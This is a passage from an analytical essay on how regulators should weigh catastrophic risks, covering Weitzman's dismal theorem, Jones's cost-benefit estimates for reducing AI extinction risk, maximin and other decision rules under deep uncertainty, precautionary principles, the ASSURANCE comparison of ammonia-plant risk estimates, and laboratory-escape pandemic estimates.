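Millner replies that the argument assumes the stored food will survive the disaster. If the disaster could destroy it too, people who saved more could still end up with nothing. Similarly, a country might cut its emissions sharply and still face some chance of catastrophic warming. Under Weitzman's assumptions, every available policy might then have an infinite expected loss, and expected value could not be used to rank them.

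Whether this happens in Millner's climate model depends on how fast the probability falls at higher temperatures, how steeply damage rises with temperature, and how averse people are to risk (η). If damage rises with the square of the temperature, as in Nordhaus's model, and the temperature distribution falls as 1/*T*², the result is infinite when η exceeds 1.5. Millner therefore thinks the theorem can apply to policy choices too. But it applies only if the harm to people's welfare has no limit, and Millner thinks the objection to that assumption is sound.

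Nordhaus's point about policy also holds in a narrower form. Regulators need to know about the worst outcomes only where their decision could make those outcomes more or less likely. For example, if an asteroid were too large for any available technology to deflect, the possibility of its impact would make the future look worse but would not help anyone choose between telescopes and rockets.

In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and his case did not rest on the infinity. His main complaint was that economists presented precise advice without showing how much it depended on their treatment of extreme outcomes.

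*Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) describes a later calculation that gives some idea of the size of the effect. The economist Simon Dietz ran a climate model with fat-tailed damage but capped losses at 99% of consumption. Assuming that governments stabilise greenhouse gases, he put the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $378 or $224, depending on how he weighed the future against the present and the rich against the poor. The US government had obtained about $43 from the same model, but with a higher discount rate, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

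Dietz's estimates are much higher, as Weitzman would have expected. But they show that discounting still matters when catastrophes are included, partly because the worst climate damage is likely to be more than a century away. Dietz could get a usable number once he set a limit on the loss.

### Pricing an extinction risk from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to an even larger possible loss. He assumes that advanced AI will be developed and that it has a 1% chance of killing everyone within about ten years. American agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the average American's share of a year's economic output, about $85,000.

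How much to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones assumes that half of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and that spending one year's entire output would eliminate half of the rest. His main calculation puts no value on future generations. He then varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best annual spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
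| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

In the main case, the country would spend nearly a sixth of its output every year for a decade to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The reduction is small, but in a country of 340 million people it prevents about 1.1 million expected deaths.

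The best amount to spend can also be zero. Jones derives a test for whether the first dollar is worth spending. The test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate (0.5), the number of years available (10), and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of output (0.6). If the product is below 1, the country should spend nothing. The product is 3 in the main case, but it would be 0.3 if the extinction risk were 0.1%.

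To allow for uncertainty about all of these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, with the extinction risk ranging from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

These results imply that anyone who thinks the risk is around 1% and that money can reduce it should support spending several percent of national output to do so. This argument doesn't rely on infinite losses or on people who have not been born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing much more to prevent catastrophes in general.

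The advice is much less useful to people who disagree about the risk, because the 1% is an assumption. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But someone who believes the risk is one in 10,000 could run the same model and conclude that the country should spend nothing.

Other economists have asked whether to develop such AI at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that it would raise economic growth to 30% a year, yet finds it worth developing only if the immediate chance of extinction is below 0.28%. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) had also weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction. Jones later summarised that work as showing that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also helped them live much longer. Extra income adds little once someone has enough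 to live comfortably, but extra years of life remain valuable.

The studies differ because they make different assumptions about the benefits. In each, the loss from extinction is large but finite, so readers can identify and dispute the assumptions that produce the result.

### When extinction is the limit

Extinction seems to cap losses, since no accident can kill more people than are alive. With a population of 8 billion and *a* at 0.5, the expected loss in the accident example is about 179,000 deaths a year, which is alarming but still usable in a cost-benefit analysis.

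But extinction would also prevent future people from being born, possibly trillions of them. If the analyst counts a trillion lives, the expected loss rises elevenfold, to about 2 million. In Jones's model, adding a single future generation almost doubles the best level of spending. Biology limits how many people can die, but a government still has to decide how much weight to give people who might never exist.

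Models based on average consumption are also misleading because they represent a catastrophe as a world in which everybody is still alive but has almost nothing. The infinite loss comes from this assumption, but in reality the population would also collapse. Millner recommends a measure that multiplies the number of people by how far their average well-being exceeds a fixed level. Under this measure, if the population falls to zero along with consumption, nobody is left to suffer infinite poverty. The total loss is then usually finite and consists of the good lives that people would otherwise have led.

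"Unbounded" should therefore not mean infinite. Doubt about the upper limit matters to a regulator when different reasonable limits lead to different decisions. If one analyst caps the loss at 8 billion lives and another at a trillion, but both would reject the product, they do not need to agree on the cap.

### A test for regulators

Nordhaus describes a test of whether extreme events determine the answer. Suppose officials are deciding how close to an earthquake fault people may build. They first ignore all earthquakes that happen less than once a century, and arrive at a distance of 100 metres. They then repeat the calculation, adding earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000 years, and so on.

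If the distance settles at, say, 150 metres, expected value has produced a usable answer, even though rare earthquakes affected it. If the distance grows from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000 without levelling off, the calculation doesn't produce a best answer. Officials can similarly raise a cap on losses step by step to see whether their decision changes.

For a chlorine plant, analysts can stop raising the cap on losses when it reaches the harm that the whole stock could do. For a self-sustaining gene drive, they would need to know which species it could reach and what would happen to the plants, animals and people that depend on them. Weitzman was fairly relaxed about genetically modified crops, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and natural selection tends to eliminate unfit ones. That reasoning does not apply to a gene drive, which can spread even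 when it harms its carriers.

If the decision keeps changing, the dismal theorem still does not imply that the regulator should ban the technology, because a ban may have a fat tail too. Weitzman himself asked how to compare the dangers of climate change with those of possible remedies, such as nuclear power and artificially cooling the planet. If both options could lead to unlimited losses, the losses from one alone do not show which is better.

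Given the theorem, analysts who leave out extreme outcomes should explain why those outcomes are impossible, why they are too unlikely to matter, or why the decision could not affect them. Weitzman compared the situation to getting advice about fire insurance from two equally credible experts, one of whom says the house needs full cover while the other says it needs none. The owner should not toss a coin, because wrongly going without insurance could cost far more than wrongly buying it. This argument is persuasive when the insurance is affordable, but much less so when precaution means giving up a medicine or a malaria control that would save many lives.

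Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Engineers may show that the harm has a physical limit, and biologists may learn whether an organism could spread beyond one island. Another question is whether people could correct a mistake in time. Nordhaus hoped that governments would learn more about the climate and adjust their policies, but Weitzman replied that about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there a century later.

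How much weight to give future generations is an ethical question that more data will not answer. If the facts are also missing, and the decision changes each time the assumed cap on losses is raised, the regulator needs a rule other than expected value, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

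## Which decision rule to use when probabilities are unknown

Under the "maximin" rule, a decision-maker chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. Decision theorists have proposed several other rules for cases where nobody can defend a probability, and these can lead to different decisions about the same technology. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision scientists have not yet agreed on how to analyse uncertain catastrophes.

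### A table for comparing the rules

Suppose a new technology is either safe or catastrophic, and a regulator can approve it, assess it first or ban it. The table gives invented payoffs in billions of dollars. Assessing a safe technology delays it, which costs $2 billion. If the technology is catastrophic, the assessment trials cause $100 billion of harm before the regulator stops them.

| | If safe | If catastrophic | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
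|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Assess first | 8 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value is 10 − 1,010*p* for approval, 8 − 108*p* for assessment and 0 for a ban. A regulator using expected value should approve the technology if *p* is below about 0.22%, assess it if *p* is between that and about 7.4%, and ban it if *p* is higher. If one expert estimates *p* at 0.1% and another at 10%, the regulator has no clear answer, because the first estimate leads to approval and the second to a ban.

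One old suggestion is to treat all outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about them. If the two outcomes are "safe" and "harmful", the probability of harm, *p*, is 50%, and the regulator bans the technology. But if an analyst divides "safe" into 19 outcomes, *p* drops to 5%, and the regulator assesses the technology instead. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this principle essentially arbitrary.

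Under maximin, the regulator bans the technology whatever *p* is. It would make the same decision if the harm from the catastrophe were a million instead of a thousand, so nobody has to set an upper limit on the harm.

Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account. Regret is the difference between what the regulator gets and the best it could have got in the same circumstances. Banning a safe technology produces a regret of 10, the benefit given up, while approving a catastrophic one produces a regret of 1,000, the loss a ban would have avoided. The regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is again a ban.

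Maximin and minimax regret give different answers if the technology is much more valuable. Suppose the payoffs if it is safe rise to 1,200 for approval and 1,198 for assessment. The largest regrets are then 1,000 for approval, 100 for assessment and 1,200 for a ban, so a regulator using minimax regret would assess the technology. A regulator using maximin would still ban it, because the worst outcomes have not changed.

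A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change its recommendation. Suppose the original table had a fourth option, a subsidy that would pay 200 if the technology were safe and lose 5,000 if it were not. The maximum regret of a ban would rise from 10 to 200, and that of the assessment-only option from 100 to 192. The regulator would then assess the technology instead of banning it. This violates a basic consistency condition that Stewart (2024) describes in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*: an acceptable option should remain acceptable when other options are taken away.

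### Using several probabilities at once

Experts who cannot agree on one probability may still agree on a range. An ambiguity-averse regulator, one that dislikes unknown odds, can calculate each option's expected value for every probability in the range and judge the option by the lowest result.

If the probability range is 0.1% to 5%, the lowest expected values are −40.5 for approval, 2.6 for assessment and 0 for a ban, so the regulator assesses the technology. If the range extends to 10%, the lowest expected value for assessment falls to −2.8, so the regulator bans the technology. With a range of 0 to 100%, this rule becomes maximin.

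A less cautious version also gives some weight to the most optimistic probability. With a range of 0.1% to 10% and equal weight on the two ends, assessment scores about 2.5 and approval scores about −41, so the regulator would assess the technology after all. But someone has to choose the weights as well as the range.

Stewart describes another method with two steps. The regulator first keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one credible probability, then chooses among them with a second rule, possibly a cautious one. If the credible probabilities range from 0.1% to 5%, the first step keeps approval and assessment but eliminates a ban, which never has the highest expected value in that range. If the second rule is maximin, the regulator assesses the technology.

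The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps a single probability but gives bad outcomes extra weight. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, starts from an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvements on it, each multiplied by a reduced version of its probability. One way to reduce a probability is to square it. Approval is then worth

−1,000 + (1 − *p*)² × 1,010

With the same adjustment for assessment, the regulator approves the technology only if *p* is below about 0.11% and bans it if *p* is above about 3.8%. Both limits are roughly half those under expected value, but a large enough benefit can still outweigh the danger. Buchak argues that policymakers should be this cautious when they decide for people whose attitudes to risk they don't know, including future people.

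Buchak later argued, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), that risk avoidance justifies precaution better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. This may be right ethically, but a regulator who doesn't know the probabilities cannot apply the formula for risk avoidance.

### When maximin makes sense

The political philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous by using it in his theory of justice. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone in New York has to choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

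The same thing can happen to the regulator. Suppose everyone agrees that *p* is between 0.02% and 0.05%. Approval has the highest expected value throughout this range, but a regulator using maximin would ban the technology.

The usual reply is that airlines have good accident statistics, and Rawls recommended maximin only where probabilities are missing or very unreliable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted Rawls's conditions into a "core precautionary principle" in 2006. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets them out, a regulator should use maximin only if:

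- nobody can know the probabilities, or they are extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

In the original table, the gain from approval is 10 and the possible loss is 1,000, so Gardiner's principle could support refusing approval. It supports a ban over an assessment only if a loss of 100 is also unacceptable. If the technology could bring a benefit of 1,200, few people would say they cared little about the gain, so the principle would no longer support using maximin.

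Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein, a legal scholar, finds it implausible that people should care little about that cost, since higher energy prices could increase poverty and unemployment. He also argues that if the cost of a precaution really is negligible, the principle is trivial, because everyone would take the precaution anyway. The principle is most useful between these extremes, where people disagree about how much they would be giving up.

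*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture what people mean by precaution, using the varied safety practices of navigation as its example. A regulator could accept this and still use Gardiner's conditions to check whether maximin suits a particular decision.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) had already proposed a less strict principle, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and known odds differ from unknown odds.

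In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein added that when harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Assessing a technology before approving it is one way to do this. Assessment leads to a loss of 2 if the technology is safe, but the regulator can still ban the technology after learning more, whereas approval may be impossible to undo.

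By 2024, Sunstein was defending maximin itself in limited cases. He argued that Harsanyi's objection still holds when the worst case is known to be unlikely, but fails when the odds are completely unknown, because nobody can then say that the worst case is unlikely. Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation but does occur, perhaps at the start of a pandemic or with a new technology.

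Even then, Sunstein would compare how large the gains and losses are. Suppose a technology could bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, the regulator should ban it, but Sunstein would allow it if a loss of $10 million is not serious. Maximin makes more sense if one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it does not require giving up much.

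Sunstein also warns against applying maximin to one hazard after another. A country might face dozens of possible catastrophes with unknown odds, as well as many lesser disasters, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spent everything on the catastrophes, it would have nothing left for the disasters it could expect. Maximin is reasonable for each catastrophe separately, but the total cost could leave the country poor.

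### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter rule for a narrower set of dangers. It defines ruin as a loss from which recovery is impossible, such as the extinction of humanity. It argues that society should avoid any action with a suspected risk of ruin unless scientists are nearly certain that the action is safe, and that the people proposing the action should have to prove this.

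Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that small risks of ruin accumulate with repetition. Repeating a gamble usually makes the average result more predictable. Someone who wins $10 on heads and nothing on tails will average close to $5 a throw in the long run. But losses average out only while the gambler can keep playing. If an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 such actions, 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. They conclude that society should act as if ruin were inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

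This conclusion depends on society continuing to take risks that do not shrink. If the first risk were one in 10,000 and safety improvements made each later risk half the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed one in 5,000. The argument is therefore stronger against a policy of accepting every small risk of ruin than against accepting a single one.

They also assume that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so any non-zero probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. But if a ban could also lead to ruin, the calculation cannot rank the options, as with Weitzman's dismal theorem.

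Their last assumption is that the harm can spread through the whole system. They therefore accept cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, whose accidents can be very bad but remain local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can cross-breed with wild plants and which almost everyone eats. They note that such varieties made up almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans in 2014. With traditional breeding, a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads, but they argue that engineers can introduce a new one everywhere at once, without that long test.

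Taleb and colleagues are right that "no harm so far" is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, but they are too quick to infer possible ruin from the wide use of modified crops. A crop can be in every supermarket and still have no known way to destroy the food supply. Farmers can also stop planting it, although they may be unable to remove its genes from wild relatives. Sunstein says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples for maximin. The ruin argument better fits a self-sustaining gene drive, which does not depend on farmers to spread.

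"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" dismisses the argument that modified crops could prevent hunger, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette. Everyone knows that the revolver in Russian roulette is loaded, so the comparison assumes that the crops are dangerous, which the paper needs to show. Its reply about golden rice, which scientists modified to provide vitamin A, is better because people may be able to get the vitamin from other sources without the risk.

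Another objection to giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe is that it rules out any trade-off with other benefits. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe and another has a 2% chance but would end malaria if no catastrophe occurred. Under a strict precautionary principle, the regulator must reject the second policy, however large its benefits. Building on work by the philosopher Martin Peterson, Stewart proves that such a principle is inconsistent with accepting even one trade-off of this kind. The proof holds even if some probabilities and values cannot be compared. Defenders of precaution must therefore either refuse all such trade-offs or accept a weaker principle.

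### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong forms of the principle are "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A rule against creating risks therefore forbids every choice.

So far, the regulator's table has shown no harm from a ban. Suppose an epidemic might break out that only the new technology could stop.

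| | If safe | If catastrophic | If safe and needed in an epidemic | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | −1,000 | 10 | −1,000 |
| Assess first | 8 | −100 | −600 | −600 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −1,500 | −1,500 |

A rule against any option that could lose more than 500 now forbids all three. Maximin still selects assessing the technology, because it compares the options with one another. Minimax regret selects the same option. Sunstein's criticism therefore applies to rules that prohibit every dangerous option, but not to rules that choose the least dangerous one.

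Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone holds the principle being criticized. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that, to be consistent, a precautionary principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. In the table, raising the limit from 500 to 700 would meet this requirement by leaving assessment as the only permitted option.

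Taleb and colleagues reply that their rule does not apply to crossing a road, which endangers only the person crossing. They also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a remedy, since remedies can have unforeseen effects. This is sensible advice when the danger comes from the technology itself. But they list pandemics among the disasters that a closely connected world makes worse, and banning a vaccine or a method of malaria control would not remove that source of danger.

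### Very small probabilities of vast harm

Suppose someone claims that a new phone has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a loss of a trillion, in the table's units. The expected loss is 1,000, which outweighs a benefit of 10. If the regulator accepts these figures, expected value requires it to reject the phone. Maximin requires the same without using the probability. If regulators accept such claims, anyone could block any product by describing a bad enough disaster.

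Gardiner answers that only realistic threats should count. The philosopher David Resnik similarly asks for scientific reasons to think a threat plausible, such as a precedent or a close analogy. This would exclude the phone unless its critics could explain how it might cause the disaster. Stories without evidence can also support opposite conclusions, since someone else might claim that the phone has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an equally large loss.

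Sunstein points out that this answer is puzzling, because calling a threat unrealistic means saying that its probability is very low, while maximin is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. The puzzle is less serious than it looks, because people can know that a probability is below some limit without knowing what it is. A physicist may be unable to say how likely a phone is to destroy a city and still be sure that the chance is less than one in a trillion.

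Regulators could then ignore any risk below a set limit, but they would have to keep track of the total risk they were ignoring. If they ignored 10,000 independent hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1% a year.

Taleb and colleagues use experience to rule out the most far-fetched dangers. Life has survived trillions of small natural disturbances, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end it. This evidence is useful for judging events like those that have already happened many times, but it is little help with an organism or machine unlike any before it. The regulator still has to judge whether a proposed way it could cause disaster is credible.

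### From the rule to the trigger

None of these rules lets a regulator decide from the hazard alone. Even under maximin, the regulator has to consider what a ban might lead to. But if a whole class of technologies has similar payoffs, legislators can apply the rule once and write the result into law as a hazard trigger. The table shows when they should choose a cut-off and when they should choose a screening trigger. Any numbers in it are based on the original payoffs.

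| Rule | Cut-off | Screening trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Catastrophe is more than 7.4% likely for technologies with the hazard | It is between 0.22% and 7.4% likely |
| Lowest expected value across a range | The highest credible probability is above 7.4% | The highest credible probability is between 0.22% and 7.4% |
| Maximin | A ban has the least bad worst outcome | Assessment has the least bad worst outcome |
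| Minimax regret | The benefits lost through a ban are below 100, the harm that trials could do | The benefits lost through a ban are above 100 |
| Avoiding ruin | Even an assessment could cause ruin | Approval could cause ruin, but a contained assessment could not |
| Gardiner's principle | His conditions hold, and the harm from trials is also unacceptable | His conditions hold for approval, but the harm from trials is acceptable |

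Legislators who maximize expected value can use the hazard only as a sign of how likely a catastrophe is. If they instead use maximin or a rule of avoiding ruin, they can set the trigger for regulation without estimating the probability, as long as the catastrophe is credible and a ban could not lead to something as bad.

Taleb and colleagues' rule is formally a rebuttable presumption, but in practice it would often work as a cut-off, because they doubt that controlled experiments can reveal every effect on a complex system. A presumption with a lower standard of proof is easier to defend. Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, argues that extra precaution is justified when false negatives are worse than false positives, or when the threatened harm is severe and irreversible. In the original table, wrongly approving the technology causes a loss of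 1,000 and wrongly banning it causes a loss of 10, so it is reasonable to make the developer prove that the technology is safe. When the technology could bring a benefit of 1,200, wrongly banning it is the worse mistake.

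## Can the probabilities be estimated?

In the last section's invented example, a regulator using expected value should approve the technology if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.22% and ban it if the probability is above 7.4%. The upper limit is about 34 times the lower one. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three may still lead to the right decision, but an error of a factor of 100 can turn an approval into a ban.

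Accident records seldom reveal errors of that size. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that if analysts predict one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident is almost no evidence that the prediction was right. If the true rate were one in 10,000 years, a plant would still have a 99.6% chance of getting through forty years without an accident, so anyone would be unlikely to notice that the estimate was a hundred times too low.

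Researchers can ask several teams to estimate the probability of an accident at the same plant. If their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one team is badly wrong. Agreement would prove less, because the teams might all have made the same mistake.

### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a comparison of this kind between 1988 and 1990, in which 11 teams assessed an ammonia store. The teams were experienced. One, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, combined the nuclear safety department of the inspection company Vinçotte with safety staff from the chemical company Solvay. In *ASSURANCE*, Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall "very large differences" in the results and say the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail.

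The ASSURANCE project (1998–2001) was a second attempt. Its seven teams came from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, the University of Bologna and research institutes in four other countries. The site was another ammonia store, with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and pipes and loading arms for filling the tanks from ships and lorries (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, 2002).

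All the teams received the same documents and visited the plant once. Each team then used its own methods to look for possible accidents, and all found the most important ones. Six teams also estimated how often each accident would happen. Their estimates differed widely, so the organisers had them recalculate with common assumptions, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year.

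| What breaks | Range of first estimates | Highest divided by lowest, at first | Highest divided by lowest, with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe | Once in 2,500 to once in 50 million years | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | Once in 4,300 to once in 29 million years | 6,800 | 44 |
| The loading arm for ships | Once in 170 to once in 240,000 years | 1,400 | 620 |
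| The loading arm for lorries | Once in 270 to once in 6.7 million years | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A pressurised tank | Once in 77,000 to once in 2 million years | 26 | 33 |
| A lorry's tank | Once in 4.3 million to once in 670 million years | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes came from different assumptions. For the 10-inch pipe, some teams analysed 10 metres and others 900. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. With shared assumptions, the range shrank from 20,000 to 6.

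They helped much less where the teams had to use judgement. Teams took failure rates from different handbooks, and sometimes chose different numbers from the same handbook. They also disagreed about which causes to include. Lauridsen and colleagues say that the recalculated estimates mostly differed by a factor of 10 to 100, except for the lorries' loading arm. But for the lorry's tank, the range widened because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

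The estimates for the lorry loading arm show how hard it is to tell which team was wrong. One team divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the lorry moves while still attached, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Handbooks had data only for the first cause, so the team guessed the other three. These guesses accounted for most of the total, which was about 350 times higher than the next highest estimate. Without that team, the estimates would have differed by a factor of about 40. But a lorry driving off with the arm attached is a realistic accident, and the lack of data on it does not mean it is rare. Dropping the highest estimate would improve agreement among the teams but would not necessarily make the answer more accurate.

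The exercise probably exaggerates the normal disagreement between teams in one respect. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues explain in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that analysts usually have much more contact with a plant's staff, whereas here all questions went through the organisers. They called for common sources of failure data and more standardised methods. These would make the teams agree more often, but an error in a shared source would make all their estimates wrong.

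### Severity was hard to estimate too

The ASSURANCE teams also disagreed about how bad an accident could be, so regulators would still face uncertain estimates if they ignored probability and considered only severity, as supporters of hazard-based rules might recommend. The teams calculated how far from the plant the ammonia would remain concentrated enough to kill about 1% of the people exposed. For a ship's tank that ruptured and spilled onto water in unfavourable weather, the answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because nobody knew how much of the ammonia would evaporate. The teams assumed anywhere from 8% to 60%.

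The teams also interpreted the question differently. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that part of the roof failed.

The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require, instead of calculating probabilities, and treated accidents that needed more failures as less likely. It ranked a broken loading arm for ships among the least likely accidents because that needed more than three failures. The other six teams' recalculated figures all make it the most likely accident on the list. Counting safeguards does not measure how reliable each one is, and four weak safeguards may be worse than one strong one.

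These disagreements affect how close to a plant people may live. In France, planners kept homes out of the area that a serious accident could reach. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, that area would have extended 570 metres by one team's estimate and 3,800 metres by another's. Dutch planners used the probability of death instead. For new plants, they set the limit at the distance where someone who stayed there all year would have a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. Five teams' comparable figures for this distance ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres.

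The Dutch distances agree surprisingly well given how much the accident frequencies differed. Gas concentration falls quickly with distance, so a much higher accident rate may change these distances only slightly. But at a limit of one in 100,000, which the Dutch used for existing plants, the distances ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

### Is the method worth using?

Rae and colleagues reviewed these two exercises and a third, in which national teams acted as inspectors and reviewed an existing risk analysis (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007, *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*). Across the exercises, Rae and colleagues found that estimates of the same event often differed by a factor of more than 1,000 and sometimes by a million. They conclude that risk assessments of this kind are not accurate enough to show whether a plant meets a numerical safety target.

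The closer an estimate is to the target, the more accurate it has to be. In an American study of five nuclear reactors, the regulator's target was at most five early deaths in a million reactor-years for any individual. For two of the reactors, the cautious upper estimate was a tenth of that. The regulator could therefore rely on the result only if the estimate was accurate to within a factor of ten, and few of the ASSURANCE estimates would have been that accurate.

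Rae and colleagues do not want to abandon the method. They believe a well-conducted assessment probably helps engineers design safer systems, even if the final number is wrong, because it makes them work out how accidents could happen. They add that nobody has tested this belief by comparing such assessments with cheaper methods that do not use numbers. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, likewise note that there is little academic research on whether these analyses are valid, considering how widely industry uses them.

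### Pandemics from laboratory escapes

Failures at a chemical plant have some precedents, because its parts have failed elsewhere. There are far fewer precedents for a pandemic caused by an escape from a laboratory that studies modified flu viruses. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated the probability of such a pandemic by multiplying two numbers.

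The first was the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected. American records for high-containment laboratories showed four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. The second was the chance that one infection would start a pandemic, which they put at between 5% and 60%. The product is

0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, or 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%

so a laboratory doing this work would cause a pandemic about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. They then multiplied by the number of people a pandemic might kill, and arrived at an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

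The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did such research, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He calculated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a rate at least three million times lower than the estimate he was replying to.

This gap comes from disagreement over whether the average infection rate applies to a particular laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many laboratories, whereas Fouchier gave his own laboratory credit for its additional safeguards, including stricter containment, vaccination, antiviral drugs and isolation of exposed staff. These lowered both the chance of an infection and the chance that an infected worker would pass it on. The small number of recorded infections does not explain the gap, because with four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true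 average rate is very likely between 0.05% and 0.5%. The number of deaths does not contribute either, because both figures are for the chance that a pandemic starts.

Fouchier was right that a careful laboratory may be much safer than the average. But multiplying the failure rates of safeguards can produce extremely small numbers. Suppose five safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in ten billion times. But if a single cause, such as a worker who ignores the rules, disables all five once in 1,000 times, the true figure is about ten million times higher. Rae and colleagues list false assumptions of independence among the common flaws in risk assessments.

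The calculation itself could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that in that case the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of 0.01% a year. The overall risk is then at least

1% × 0.01% = one in a million a year

which is about 33,000 times his estimate. A regulator who accepted almost everything Fouchier said should still not use his number. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range has weaknesses too, especially the chance of wide spread, which came from models and not from observed escapes. But it starts from recorded infections, and a regulator could reasonably adjust it downwards for a laboratory that showed its safeguards worked in practice.

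### Turning AI test results into a risk

Advanced AI is too new to have a comparable record of catastrophes. Analysts can measure what a model can do, but they have to estimate how much more harm people, or the model itself, would cause as a result.

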